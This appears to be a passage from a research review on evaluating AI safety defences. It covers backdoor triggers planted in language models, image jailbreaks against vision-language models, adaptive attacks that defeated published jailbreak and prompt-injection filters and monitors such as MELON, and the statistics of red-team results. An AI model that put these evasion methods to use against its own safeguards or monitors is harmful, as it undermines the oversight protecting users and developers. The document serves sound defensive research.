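| Power of the attack that failed | Belief in robustness, starting from 10% | Belief in robustness, starting from 50% |
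|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (GBDA) | 10% | 51% |
| 11.1% (ARCA) | 11% | 53% |
| 30.6% (ARCA with ten times the tokens) | 14% | 59% |
| 95% (pass mark for image attacks) | 69% | 95% |

The conclusion also depends on how likely the defence seemed to be strong before the test. Because later attacks have broken most published defences for image classifiers, a sceptic might put that probability at 10%. If an attack that breaks 95% of weak defences then fails, the sceptic is still left with a 31% chance that the defence is weak.

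The calculation assumes that an attack's power on problems with known solutions carries over to real ones, and ARCA's results show how uncertain this assumption can be. If ARCA's power against Vicuna were 84%, its success rate on GPT-2 with toxic targets, a failure would raise belief that no solution exists from 50% to about 86%. If its power were 11.1%, its success rate on the other GPT-2 problems, the same failure would raise that belief only to 53%. To narrow this range, a researcher would need problems with known solutions on Vicuna, with targets and token limits like those of the real test.

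Failures on many goals are not necessarily strong evidence that a model is robust, because they often have a common cause. If an attack had an independent 11% chance of success on each of 100 vulnerable goals, it would fail on all of them less than once in 100,000 times. That calculation does not apply when one error can cause every failure. The coding error in the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues affected the attack on every image, so testing more images would not have exposed it.

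### Planted triggers in language models

Researchers can also plant a weakness in a language model by training it. One such weakness is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular word. An attacker can create a backdoor by adding examples with the trigger to the training data. If an auditor searches a model for triggers and finds none, the model may be clean or the search may be too weak, so the auditor should also run the search on a model with a known trigger as a positive control.

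*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 models with planted backdoors for this purpose, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger stops it from refusing harmful requests, makes its tone negative, or makes it label harmful prompts as safe. As a negative control for each configuration, the team also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

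The team assumed that the auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Under these conditions, GCG and similar searches never recovered a planted trigger, but found other text that worked as a general jailbreak.

This zero means something different from a zero in the GPT-2 test. Carlini and colleagues accepted any input that produced the target, so a zero there meant the attack had found nothing. Hughes and colleagues accepted only the planted trigger, so a search that scored zero may still have made the model misbehave in some other way. Such a search may be a strong attack even though it is useless for identifying the backdoor.

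A simpler method, trying candidate tokens one by one, did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and tested each candidate in about 150 prompts. The trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 tests and was among the top three in 17. This would almost never happen by chance, so a trigger often stands out once someone tries it. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted the candidates at the position used in training. A real auditor would have to guess both the trigger and its position, and a list of single tokens would not contain a multi-word trigger.

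Ranking first was also meaningless in some cases. On one Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe. The team trained another version of that model to stop refusing when the trigger was present. On that version, the trigger ranked only 345th because so many other candidates worked.

Researchers need to check that a planted weakness is present, because training does not always install it. The strongest backdoor meant to give OLMo-3-7B a negative tone produced that tone in 5% of responses with the trigger and 2% without it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 8% and 1%. If a search found no trigger in these models, that would not count against the search, because the triggers had so little effect. Finding solutions by brute force avoids this problem because it confirms each one before the test begins.

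Phrases other than the intended trigger can also activate a backdoor. When the researchers trained a Llama model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the behaviour, with success rates of up to 97%. An auditor who found one of those names would in practice have found the backdoor, but would fail a test that accepted only the planted phrase.

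### Wrong passes and wrong failures

The image experiments show that tests of this kind can err in both directions. All 13 defences that Zimmermann and colleagues examined were weak, so all 13 original evaluations should have failed, but two passed.

One of these evaluations, of a defence by Sen and colleagues, misapplied a sound attack. The attack tried to change whatever label the classifier had given, even a wrong one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not detect this error because a rebuilt classifier always labels the original image correctly. The other evaluation passed because the test was too easy; the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time.

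The opposite error occurred with four of the improved attacks, which scored below 95% on the planted problems even though they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the real defences. An attack can therefore break a defence and still fail the test. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that even stronger attacks on some of these defences may exist.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation. An attack may find every planted solution and still miss a real weakness of another kind. Their sample contained no defence that proved robust, so it cannot show how often an evaluation of a good defence would fail the test. They compare failing the test to an error in a mathematical proof, which leaves the theorem unproven but possibly true.

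An attack's strength also depends on the defence it faces, so an attack that passes this test on one model may still fail on another. A researcher who adds a new defence to Vicuna would need to plant problems with known solutions in the defended version. If the attack misses them, the researcher would need to adapt the attack to that defence before interpreting its failures.

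## Image attacks that did not transfer

Many chatbots accept pictures as well as text. An attacker with a copy of such a model's weights can adjust a picture's pixels until the model answers harmful requests. Most commercial developers keep their weights private, so an attacker targeting their models would have to build the picture on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on other models.

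*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found almost no transfer. The team had reason to expect some, because attacks on image classifiers often transfer, and Zou and colleagues had reported that text found with GCG on open models also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. When the images did not transfer, the team tried easier versions of the task until some did.

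### How the experiment worked

A typical open vision-language model has three parts. A vision component turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a connector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues used more than 40 such models. Most came from Prismatic, a suite of models that combine different vision components, language models and training data. They built 18 of the models themselves, using newer language models.

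Each attack began with random noise or an ordinary photograph. The team had a list of harmful requests, each with a prewritten harmful answer, and adjusted the pixels to make those answers more likely. A single picture had to work for every request and, when they attacked a group of models, on every model in the group. They attacked 30 models one at a time, then three groups of eight, and tried the pictures on models they had not used to make them.

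The team measured the outcome in two ways. The first was the probability that the target model assigned to the prewritten answers, which requires no judge but doesn't count equally harmful answers in different words. For the second, Claude 3 Opus rated each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the team rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. These percentages are average ratings, not attack success rates, so 87.5% corresponds to an average rating of 4.5. The team also tried two existing safety classifiers, LlamaGuard 2 and one from the HarmBench benchmark, but rejected them because their verdicts often differed from the researchers' own.

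The baseline was the score with the starting picture, before any optimisation. Without it, the team could have mistaken ordinary compliance for transfer, because several of the language models had no safety training and building a vision-language model can undo such training in the others. In two of the experiments, the scores without an attack were about 15% and 30%.

### What the controls ruled out

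The images worked on every model they were optimised against, and the search took fewer than 500 steps, so a coding error or a weak search can't explain why they failed on other models. They also worked on requests that the team had kept out of the optimisation, so they were not merely overfitted to particular requests.

The images had little or no effect on other models. The team varied the vision component, the language model, its safety training, the starting image and the set of requests, but none of these changes made a difference. Attacking eight models at once did not help either, although it took no more steps than attacking one. The result was the same on both measures, so the failure did not depend on Claude's judgement or on the exact wording of the prewritten answers.

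These controls show that the pictures were effective attacks, but not that the experiment could have detected transfer. Showing that required at least one case where transfer happened. The team looked for one among models nearly identical to the attacked model, on which the pictures scored about 87.5%.

| How the target differed from the attacked model | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Extra training data | Rating rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
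| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| A separate first stage of training for the connector | No transfer |
| A different vision component or language model | Little or no transfer |

The targets in the first row had the same vision component and language model as the attacked model, and their connectors started from the same random values. Their scores show that the measurement could detect partial transfer. The second row is weaker evidence of this, because Schaeffer and colleagues mention that scores on many of their models fluctuated by about ten points through random sampling alone. A rise from 30% to 40% could therefore be mostly noise. For the same reason, "little or no transfer" could hide a gain of a few points, which might matter to an attacker who can try many times.

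In a final experiment, the team attacked eight of nine closely related models together and tested the resulting image on the ninth. The image scored close to the maximum on this target, unless the target was the model with the separate stage of connector training. Groups of eight varied models had produced no transfer, so the similarity of the models mattered more than their number. The team could not say exactly how similar two models have to be for an attack to transfer.

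Unlike a planted-solution test, these graded positive controls show how the result changes as the target becomes less like the attacked model, and therefore where the null result begins. The null result covers images optimised in this way and tested on models that are not close relatives of those attacked. Schaeffer and colleagues also limit their claim about vision-language models (VLMs), writing that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist" and that a different optimisation method might have changed their findings.

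### A rival claim without a baseline

Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had reported the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model*. They created attack images using three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that the images transferred to four other models. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper gave no success rates without the attack. It reported a success rate of about 25% on one target, LLaVA, which is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models with no attack.

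Niu and colleagues also published a harmful response from LLaVA as an example of strong transfer. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request without an image, it gave almost the same response. This one example doesn't show that the other reported successes would also have occurred without an image. The judge was also a problem because it relied on keyword matching.

### From a base model to its fine-tuned copies

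Many companies fine-tune open models, so an attacker may have access to the original version of a private model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, tested this situation with Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model. They used the original model to create attack images, then tried the images on copies they had fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests more reliably.

An ordinary optimised picture still worked between 41% and 71% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter copies in which this training had left the vision component unchanged. If the training had changed the vision component, the picture never worked. Wang and colleagues then made two changes. They added small random changes to the vision component's weights at every step of the search, so that the picture had to work on many slightly different models. They also added an instruction to the request, telling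 the model how to begin its answer. These were the success rates on a copy in which the safety training had changed every part:

| Picture | Request alone | Request with added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimised picture | 0% | 1.9% |
| Picture built with random weight changes | 17.7% | 86.5% |

The instruction with no picture also scored 1.9%, so the text alone does not explain the result. Most of the success came from combining the instruction with the picture, with an interaction of about 67 points.

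The success rate is a weak measure of how useful the answers were, because a response counted if it had the intended opening and no stock refusal phrase, and the instruction asked for that opening. A separate test avoided both problems by having the model continue passages of text, with a picture but no added instruction, and using a classifier to look for toxic language. The classifier found toxic language in 58% of continuations with the new picture, compared with 15% without an attack and 8% with an ordinary optimised picture. The ordinary optimised picture serves as a negative control, and its low rate shows that attaching a strange picture does not by itself make the model toxic.

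These results extend the earlier finding about closely related models. Wang and colleagues replaced the eight real related models with simulated ones, so they needed only the original model. They acknowledge that their images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the original model.

### Why text might transfer when pictures do not

Schaeffer and colleagues had not tested their Prismatic models with a kind of attack already known to transfer. If text attacks had also failed to transfer, the image attacks might have failed because of something about the models rather than because they used images. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) added this control in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They ran GCG on pairs of Prismatic models, using 25 requests and no images, and tested the resulting text on 14 others.

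Every text attack transferred to some of the other models. Success on the targets ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the target's language model came from the same family as those attacked. Sharing a vision component made little difference. The text was made by attacking only two models at a time, while images made by attacking eight had failed to transfer, so the number of attacked models does not explain the contrast.

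Gupta and colleagues propose that an attack transfers if it changes data that all the models read in the same way, but usually doesn't if it changes a model's internal representation, the numbers the model computes from that data. This is because two models can give the same answers while arranging these numbers differently. They argue that text is the data for a vision-language model, while a picture acts more like a direct change to the model's internal numbers, because each model's connector translates pictures differently.

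They first worked this out for a simple network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the network's representation of the input x and w is the list of weights that turns the representation into an output. Suppose φ(x) has two numbers and w is (1, 0), so the output is just the first number. Adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the output by 1. Now take a second network that stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn and reads it with the weights (0, 1). It gives the same output for every input, so any change to x changes both outputs equally. But adding (1, 0) to the second network's representation does nothing, because its weight on the first number is 0.

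With more dimensions and a random rotation, the share of the attack's effect that survives is zero on average, and its typical size is about:

√(2 / (πH))

H is the number of dimensions. For H = 4,096, this is about 1.2%, and half the time the change pushes the output in the wrong direction. The team acknowledges that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the calculation illustrates the idea but doesn't show that it holds in practice.

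The second test used ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers at the start of their training. Attacks that changed the pixels transferred from one classifier to another. Attacks that changed the internal representations worked on the classifiers they were made for, but they transferred only occasionally at the first layer and hardly ever at later layers. The first-layer representations may not yet have diverged much between classifiers.

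For the third test, Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed directly into a model in place of words. These mostly failed on other models. But the attack was unstable and sometimes failed even on the model it was built for, and those runs can't be used to judge transfer. As a positive control, the team tested 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, and soft prompts transferred consistently between them.

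The researchers then compared the models' representations. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the related versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. A second measure, which compares the overall structure of the representations, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. A high score on the second measure therefore does not seem to be enough for an attack to transfer.

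In the last test, Gupta and colleagues looked for the part of vision-language models that blocks transfer. They bypassed the vision component and the connector, and optimised the numbers that the language model receives from them. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the connector is the obstacle. That explanation also fits the 2024 result, in which a separate stage of connector training prevented transfer between otherwise similar models. But soft prompts also go straight into a language model, and they had failed to transfer between independent models. The two results are compatible if the language models in the last test were more alike than those in the soft-prompt test, so the connector may not be the only obstacle.

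### UltraBreak and the added text

Schaeffer and colleagues had also suggested that the attacks failed to transfer because the search had too many possible pictures to choose from, so it could easily find one that exploited the peculiarities of a single model. They estimated that their pictures had about 10^2,000,000 possible versions, while GCG chooses among at most about 10^100 texts. They thought that restricting the picture might help.

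In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this approach with the UltraBreak attack. During the search, they moved, rotated and resized the picture at random, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and rewarded answers close in meaning to the intended one rather than requiring exact words. They used a single model, Qwen2-VL-7B, for the search and produced one picture for all requests.

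| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Open models, mostly from one suite | Five other open models and several commercial ones |
| Text sent with the picture | The harmful request | The request and an instruction on how to begin the answer |
| Restrictions on the picture | None | Smoothness and random transformations |
| Success measure | Probability of prewritten answers; ratings by Claude 3 Opus | Yes-or-no verdicts by a HarmBench classifier; StrongREJECT on one set of requests |
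| Baseline | The picture before optimisation | The plain request, other attacks and the added text alone |

UltraBreak succeeded 52% of the time on AdvBench requests to the five other open models, compared with 6% for the plain requests. The HarmBench classifier belongs to the same family as one that Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected. But StrongREJECT scores also rose, from 0.02 to 0.55 on one target and from 0.02 to 0.19 on another, so the successes were not just replies that opened cooperatively.

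Part of the gain could still have come from the added instruction. Cui and colleagues tested four of the five targets with that text and no picture. They also tried a picture built without the restrictions:

| Target | Plain request | Added text, no picture | Unrestricted picture | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
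| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the text accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, so the 92.9% success rate is not evidence that the picture transferred. On the other three targets, the text alone rarely succeeded, and the full attack succeeded much more often. The full attack also did far better on those targets than the unrestricted picture, which suggests that the restrictions helped.

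Cui and colleagues did not test the same text with an unoptimised picture, the baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. On SafeBench, another set of requests, GLM-4.1V complied with 46% of the plain requests but only 8% when the text was added. Adding an unrestricted picture to the text raised the rate to 48%, and the full attack reached 66%. The unrestricted picture may have transferred to this model, or the presence of any picture may cancel the effect of the text. Testing the text with an ordinary photograph would have helped to separate these explanations.

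Cui and colleagues also tried three wordings of the opening that the model was instructed to use. The success rate on GLM-4.1V stayed between 66% and 72%, and they concluded that the attack works through the picture and does not depend on the prompt. However, all three prompts included an instruction on how to begin, so the comparison shows only that the exact wording of the opening matters little.

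The evidence from commercial models is weaker. On three small ones, the average success rate rose from 20% to 32%, with no test of the text alone. On GPT-5 it rose from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. Judging by these percentages, the test used about 50 requests, so the gain on GPT-5 would be a single request. Cui and colleagues say the attack transferred poorly because these two models are much larger. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved when the attacked model was larger or the target was smaller.

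The 2024 null result concerned unrestricted pictures sent with the harmful request alone, and UltraBreak does not contradict it. In UltraBreak's experiments, unrestricted pictures again transferred poorly to most targets. But the 2024 paper also suggested that vision-language models may be more robust to transfer attacks than other models, and UltraBreak's results on open models are evidence against that broader suggestion.

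UltraBreak's pictures transferred between model families whose connectors presumably differ, which may also limit how far the explanation from Gupta and colleagues applies. Shapes resembling letters appeared in the pictures under the restrictions. Cui and colleagues think different models recognise these shapes because many models learn to read text in images. If so, the pictures may work more like shared data than like changes to one model's internal numbers, but neither team tested this.

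None of the open models that Cui and colleagues attacked belong to the Prismatic suite. Running UltraBreak on Prismatic models with only the harmful request as text would show whether its pictures succeed where the earlier ones failed. Adding the instruction and testing it with both the optimised picture and an unoptimised one would show how much of any further gain came from the text.

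## Twelve defences that had reported near-zero attack success

Developers can supplement the protection a model gets from its own training with a separate defence, such as an input filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, most rates rose above 90%. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

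### Four types of defence

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage, found by automated search, that is meant to prevent harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and the other two target prompt injections.

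Four of the defences are filters that flag suspicious text: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the input, and treats a missing key as a sign of an injection. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions both times.

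Nasr and colleagues used four classes of attack and chose whichever they expected to work best on each defence. They used gradient-based attacks only on RPO. For the learned attacks, they trained a language model by trial and error to write them. In the search-based attacks, a language model repeatedly revised earlier attempts. For the human attacks, they ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

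The search succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The learned attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the team tried against StruQ. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, the search succeeded about 90% of the time or more against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

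The earlier and later tests of three of the defences compare as follows. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks, such as handling email, while reading data that may contain planted instructions.

| | MetaSecAlign | MELON, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Data Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attack | Static AgentDojo attacks | Static AgentDojo attack | Hand-designed attacks and GCG |
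| Earlier result | 2%, as published | 0%, when Nasr and colleagues ran it | Almost no injections missed, as published |
| New attack | Search | Search | Learned |
| New budget | Up to 800 queries per scenario | Up to 800 queries per scenario | 32 sessions of five attempts per case |
| Targets | 80 AgentDojo scenarios | 80 AgentDojo scenarios | Swapping two text-classification tasks |
| Judge | Automatic check of the agent's actions | Automatic check of the agent's actions | Accuracy on the attacker's task |
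| New result | 96% | 89% | Over 80% accuracy on both tasks |

The MetaSecAlign comparison is the clearest because the benchmark stayed the same. Nasr and colleagues also ran a static attack on MetaSecAlign and got a 5% success rate, close to the published 2%, which suggests that their set-up matched the original. For Data Sentinel, the measure changed along with the attack, so it would be wrong to describe the result as a rise from zero to 80%.

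### Running the attack without the defence

A low attack success rate is evidence for a defence only if the same attack, with the same code and budget, succeeds on the undefended model. Suppose two teams each test a defence on 100 harmful goals and report an attack success rate of 1%. Without the defence, the first team's attack succeeded on 5 goals and the second team's on 90.

The first defence reduced the number of successes by four. If it had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 5 and 1 would occur about 21% of the time. The other 95 goals provide no evidence about the defence, because the attack failed on them even without it. The second defence reduced the number of successes by 89, which chance cannot explain, and its test used an attack shown to work on this model.

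The results for Spotlighting come close to the first case. Nasr and colleagues mention that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences. For Spotlighting, that figure comes from a test on the MetaSecAlign model, where the same attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting, so the defence reduced the number of successes from four to one in 80 scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 30% of the time without Spotlighting and 28% with it. On GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded even with no added defence, so the seven 0% results with defences added to that model are no evidence that any of them worked.

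In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show how a filter can get credit for the model's own refusals. They tested two filters that read only text, using harmful requests that appeared as text inside a picture. On one Qwen model, neither filter blocked any requests, but the system could still look well protected because only 4% of the requests succeeded with either filter. The rate without a filter was 6%. On Pixtral-12B, a model that refuses less often, the success rate was 60% without a filter and 59% and 61% with the two text filters. A third filter, which could read pictures, reduced it to 2%.

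A researcher can tell a filter's refusals from the model's own without rerunning the experiment, because the filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. On a third model, Zhang and colleagues found that one defended system refused all 100 requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. Another defended system refused 91 requests, and the filter produced none of those refusals.

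They also found that evaluators can accidentally give a filter information it would not have in use. Some attacks disguise a request by encoding it. A filter blocked 98 of 100 when the test software gave it the original request, but 28 to 30 when it received only the encoded version. Several published test programs cannot distinguish between these two inputs, so researchers who copy them may repeat the error.

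### When the attack ignores the defence

An attack may work well on the undefended model and fail against a defence only because nobody adapted it. These are the results that Nasr and colleagues obtained on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed and the median number of queries before the search first succeeded:

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries |
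|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MELON and PIGuard reduced the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero. They stopped an attack that worked without them, but the search results show that this is little evidence of how they perform against other attacks. The static attack worked nearly as well against Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor as it did with no defence, so an adaptive attack was hardly needed to expose their weakness.

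Carlini and colleagues give a reason to expect this pattern. Researchers developed existing attacks and chose their default settings by testing them on existing defences, so there is a good chance that the attacks will work badly on a new defence. For example, some defences for image classifiers disrupt the gradient that attacks such as PGD follow, but leave weaknesses that an attack can find without using the gradient.

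Beyer and colleagues describe a similar case with R2D2, a language model trained against GCG. It also resists other attacks that try to force the same opening words, but remains vulnerable to PAIR, which depends less on a particular opening. Testing R2D2 with several attacks of the first kind would therefore make the evaluation seem more varied than it is.

The MELON experiment separates the effect of knowing about the defence from the effect of searching harder. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON, and 95% of the time when the attacking model was given full information about how it worked. Most of the attack's success therefore did not depend on knowledge of the defence.

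Adapting attacks to each defence makes defences harder to compare. *AgentSecBench*, a 2026 benchmark for AI agents, gives every defence the same attack, on the ground that a comparison is meaningless if one defence faces a stronger attack than another. But attacks adapted to different defences necessarily differ. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) instead keeps the search procedure and budget the same, running the search once without its guard and again against the finished guard. Attack success fell in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% in one category but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another.

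Even an adaptive search can miss weaknesses. On 29 scenarios that both the search and the contest covered, the search succeeded in 69%, but at least one participant succeeded in every one, so the search's failures in the other 31% did not mean those systems were secure. This comparison favours people, since dozens or hundreds of them might try a scenario while the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search.

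### Whether harmless requests still get answered

A program that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The control for this is to send the model harmless requests, with and without the defence, and count how many get a proper answer.

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the lowest rate for any added defence, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Some of PIGuard's apparent protection might therefore come from interrupting the agent's work in general. Nasr and colleagues say that all the filters substantially reduced usefulness, but in their results the agent still completed 72% of its ordinary tasks with PromptGuard, which did little to stop the search.

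The same problem can affect the attack score directly. The Protect AI filter sometimes made the attacker's task impossible by wrongly flagging the secret to be stolen as an attack and removing it. Nasr and colleagues reasonably excluded those tasks for that filter, so its score covers a different set of tasks from the others.

Harmless requests that look dangerous are a harder test for a defence than ordinary requests. XSTest collects such requests, including one about how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues found that many studies of defences check whether the model can still answer exam-style questions but not whether it refuses requests like these. They recommend always reporting both safety and unnecessary refusals, and note that measuring unnecessary refusals takes little compute because each request needs only one response.

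Harmless requests can also reveal that a filter isn't working at all. In the experiment with pictures, the two text filters blocked none of the 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests that looked suspicious, or 100 ordinary ones. The filters never received the pictures, so letting the harmless ones through didn't show that they could distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones. When the same requests were sent as text, both filters blocked far more harmful than harmless ones.

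### What zero successes can rule out

As with repeated requests, the chance of no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate after n trials with no successes:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Trials with no successes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |

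For example, *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that two coordinated adaptive attacks succeeded in none of 30 scenarios. On that evidence alone, the true success rate could be as high as 9.5%. The defence also has a mathematical guarantee, which does not depend on the number of trials, that an attacker cannot authorise certain actions.

The bound covers only the kind of attack that the researcher sampled. If the static attack on undefended GPT-5 Mini ran on all 80 scenarios, its 0% success rate gives an upper bound of 3.7%. The search then succeeded on 75%, which doesn't contradict the bound because the search was a different attack.

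Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation to argue that critics have gone too far in dismissing safety benchmarks. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 0.5% of one kind of prompt. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14, which is substantial evidence. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. The developer needs 299 prompts to have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers when the true rate is 1%, and 2,995 prompts when it is 0.1%.

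The encouraging part of this argument applies only to prompts drawn from the same source as the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the harm rate for a different mix of prompts, such as one chosen by an attacker, unless something links that mix to the tested one. The mathematics is old, as Kaur acknowledges, and the harm rates in the calculations are assumed.

Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 messages, basing each on the reply to the last. By this rule, a search with up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios would provide at most 80 trials, even if it made all 64,000 queries.

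Similar prompts also reduce the amount of independent evidence. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 300 prompts in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 158, which would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and recommends a statistical model that accounts for the groups directly.

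A published result may not make clear what counted as a trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four failures among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce a failure (between 0.33% and 3.09%), but not the share of responses that are harmful. Kaur reviewed nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

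How strongly a failed campaign supports a model's safety depends on how often the same procedure succeeds on unsafe models and on models whose risk is acceptable. In Kaur's invented example, two procedures each succeed on 90% of unsafe models, but the first succeeds on 10% of acceptable models and the second on 85%. One failure of the first is slightly stronger evidence of safety than five failures of the second.

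### Checking the re-tests

Nasr and colleagues made a strong claim about twelve defences, so their own experiments need the same scrutiny. For most of the eight defences tested on AgentDojo, they reported results for the same models without the defence. They did not include attack success rates for undefended models in their tables for RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ or Data Sentinel. The attacks clearly worked on these four defences, so no separate positive control was needed, but without a baseline we cannot tell how much protection each defence still gave.

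The available baselines do not always support the conclusion that prompting defences offer no improvement. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of the 80 scenarios without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, a difference of about 22 scenarios. The team ran the search once per scenario and notes that results vary a great deal between runs. They think a larger budget would produce a high success rate on this model too, but running the search several times with and without Spotlighting would show whether the difference is real.

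Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack must stay within the defence's stated threat model, because an attack outside it does not refute any claim made for the defence. Nasr and colleagues gave the search each filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker might not see. Without that score, the search might have needed more queries or succeeded less often. For MELON, the result obtained without inside knowledge of the defence addresses this concern.

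The judges also need checking. The team used a HarmBench classifier to guide the learned attack on Circuit Breakers and RPO, and apparently also to score the results. An attack trained on a classifier's scores may learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. This is a particular concern for the reported 100% attack success, because Beyer and colleagues mention evidence that judges produce more false positives on Circuit Breakers models than on others.

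Nasr and colleagues knew that an attack could exploit the scoring. In one experiment with StruQ, the learned attack repeated a string many times, which made the model echo it and earned a high score that was not evidence about the defence. They write that they checked all attacks by hand to rule out such exploits. This is a better safeguard than most studies have, but they don't report how many apparent successes they rejected or how often reviewers agreed.

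For AgentDojo, software checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction, so the judgement is less subjective. An attack counts as successful in the reported rates even if the agent failed to do what its user had asked. A user might notice such a failure, so an attacker who needed to stay hidden could have a lower success rate.

### The value of raising an attacker's cost

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take. They argue that a defence that falls to a group of ordinary processors running for 24 hours is not secure in the way good encryption is.

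A company choosing a defence may also reasonably care about how much effort an attack takes. Many attackers copy published prompts and give up if these fail, and MELON and PIGuard stopped the static attack completely on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues say that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attacks as part of a broader defence.

The number of queries also matters if somebody is watching for failed attempts. PIGuard raised the median number before a success from 13 to 46. If monitoring had a 5% chance of catching each failed attempt, an attacker who succeeded on the 13th try would have a 46% chance of being caught first, and one who succeeded on the 46th would have a 90% chance. The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate how many queries it takes to attack PIGuard. But an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system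 avoids the monitoring.

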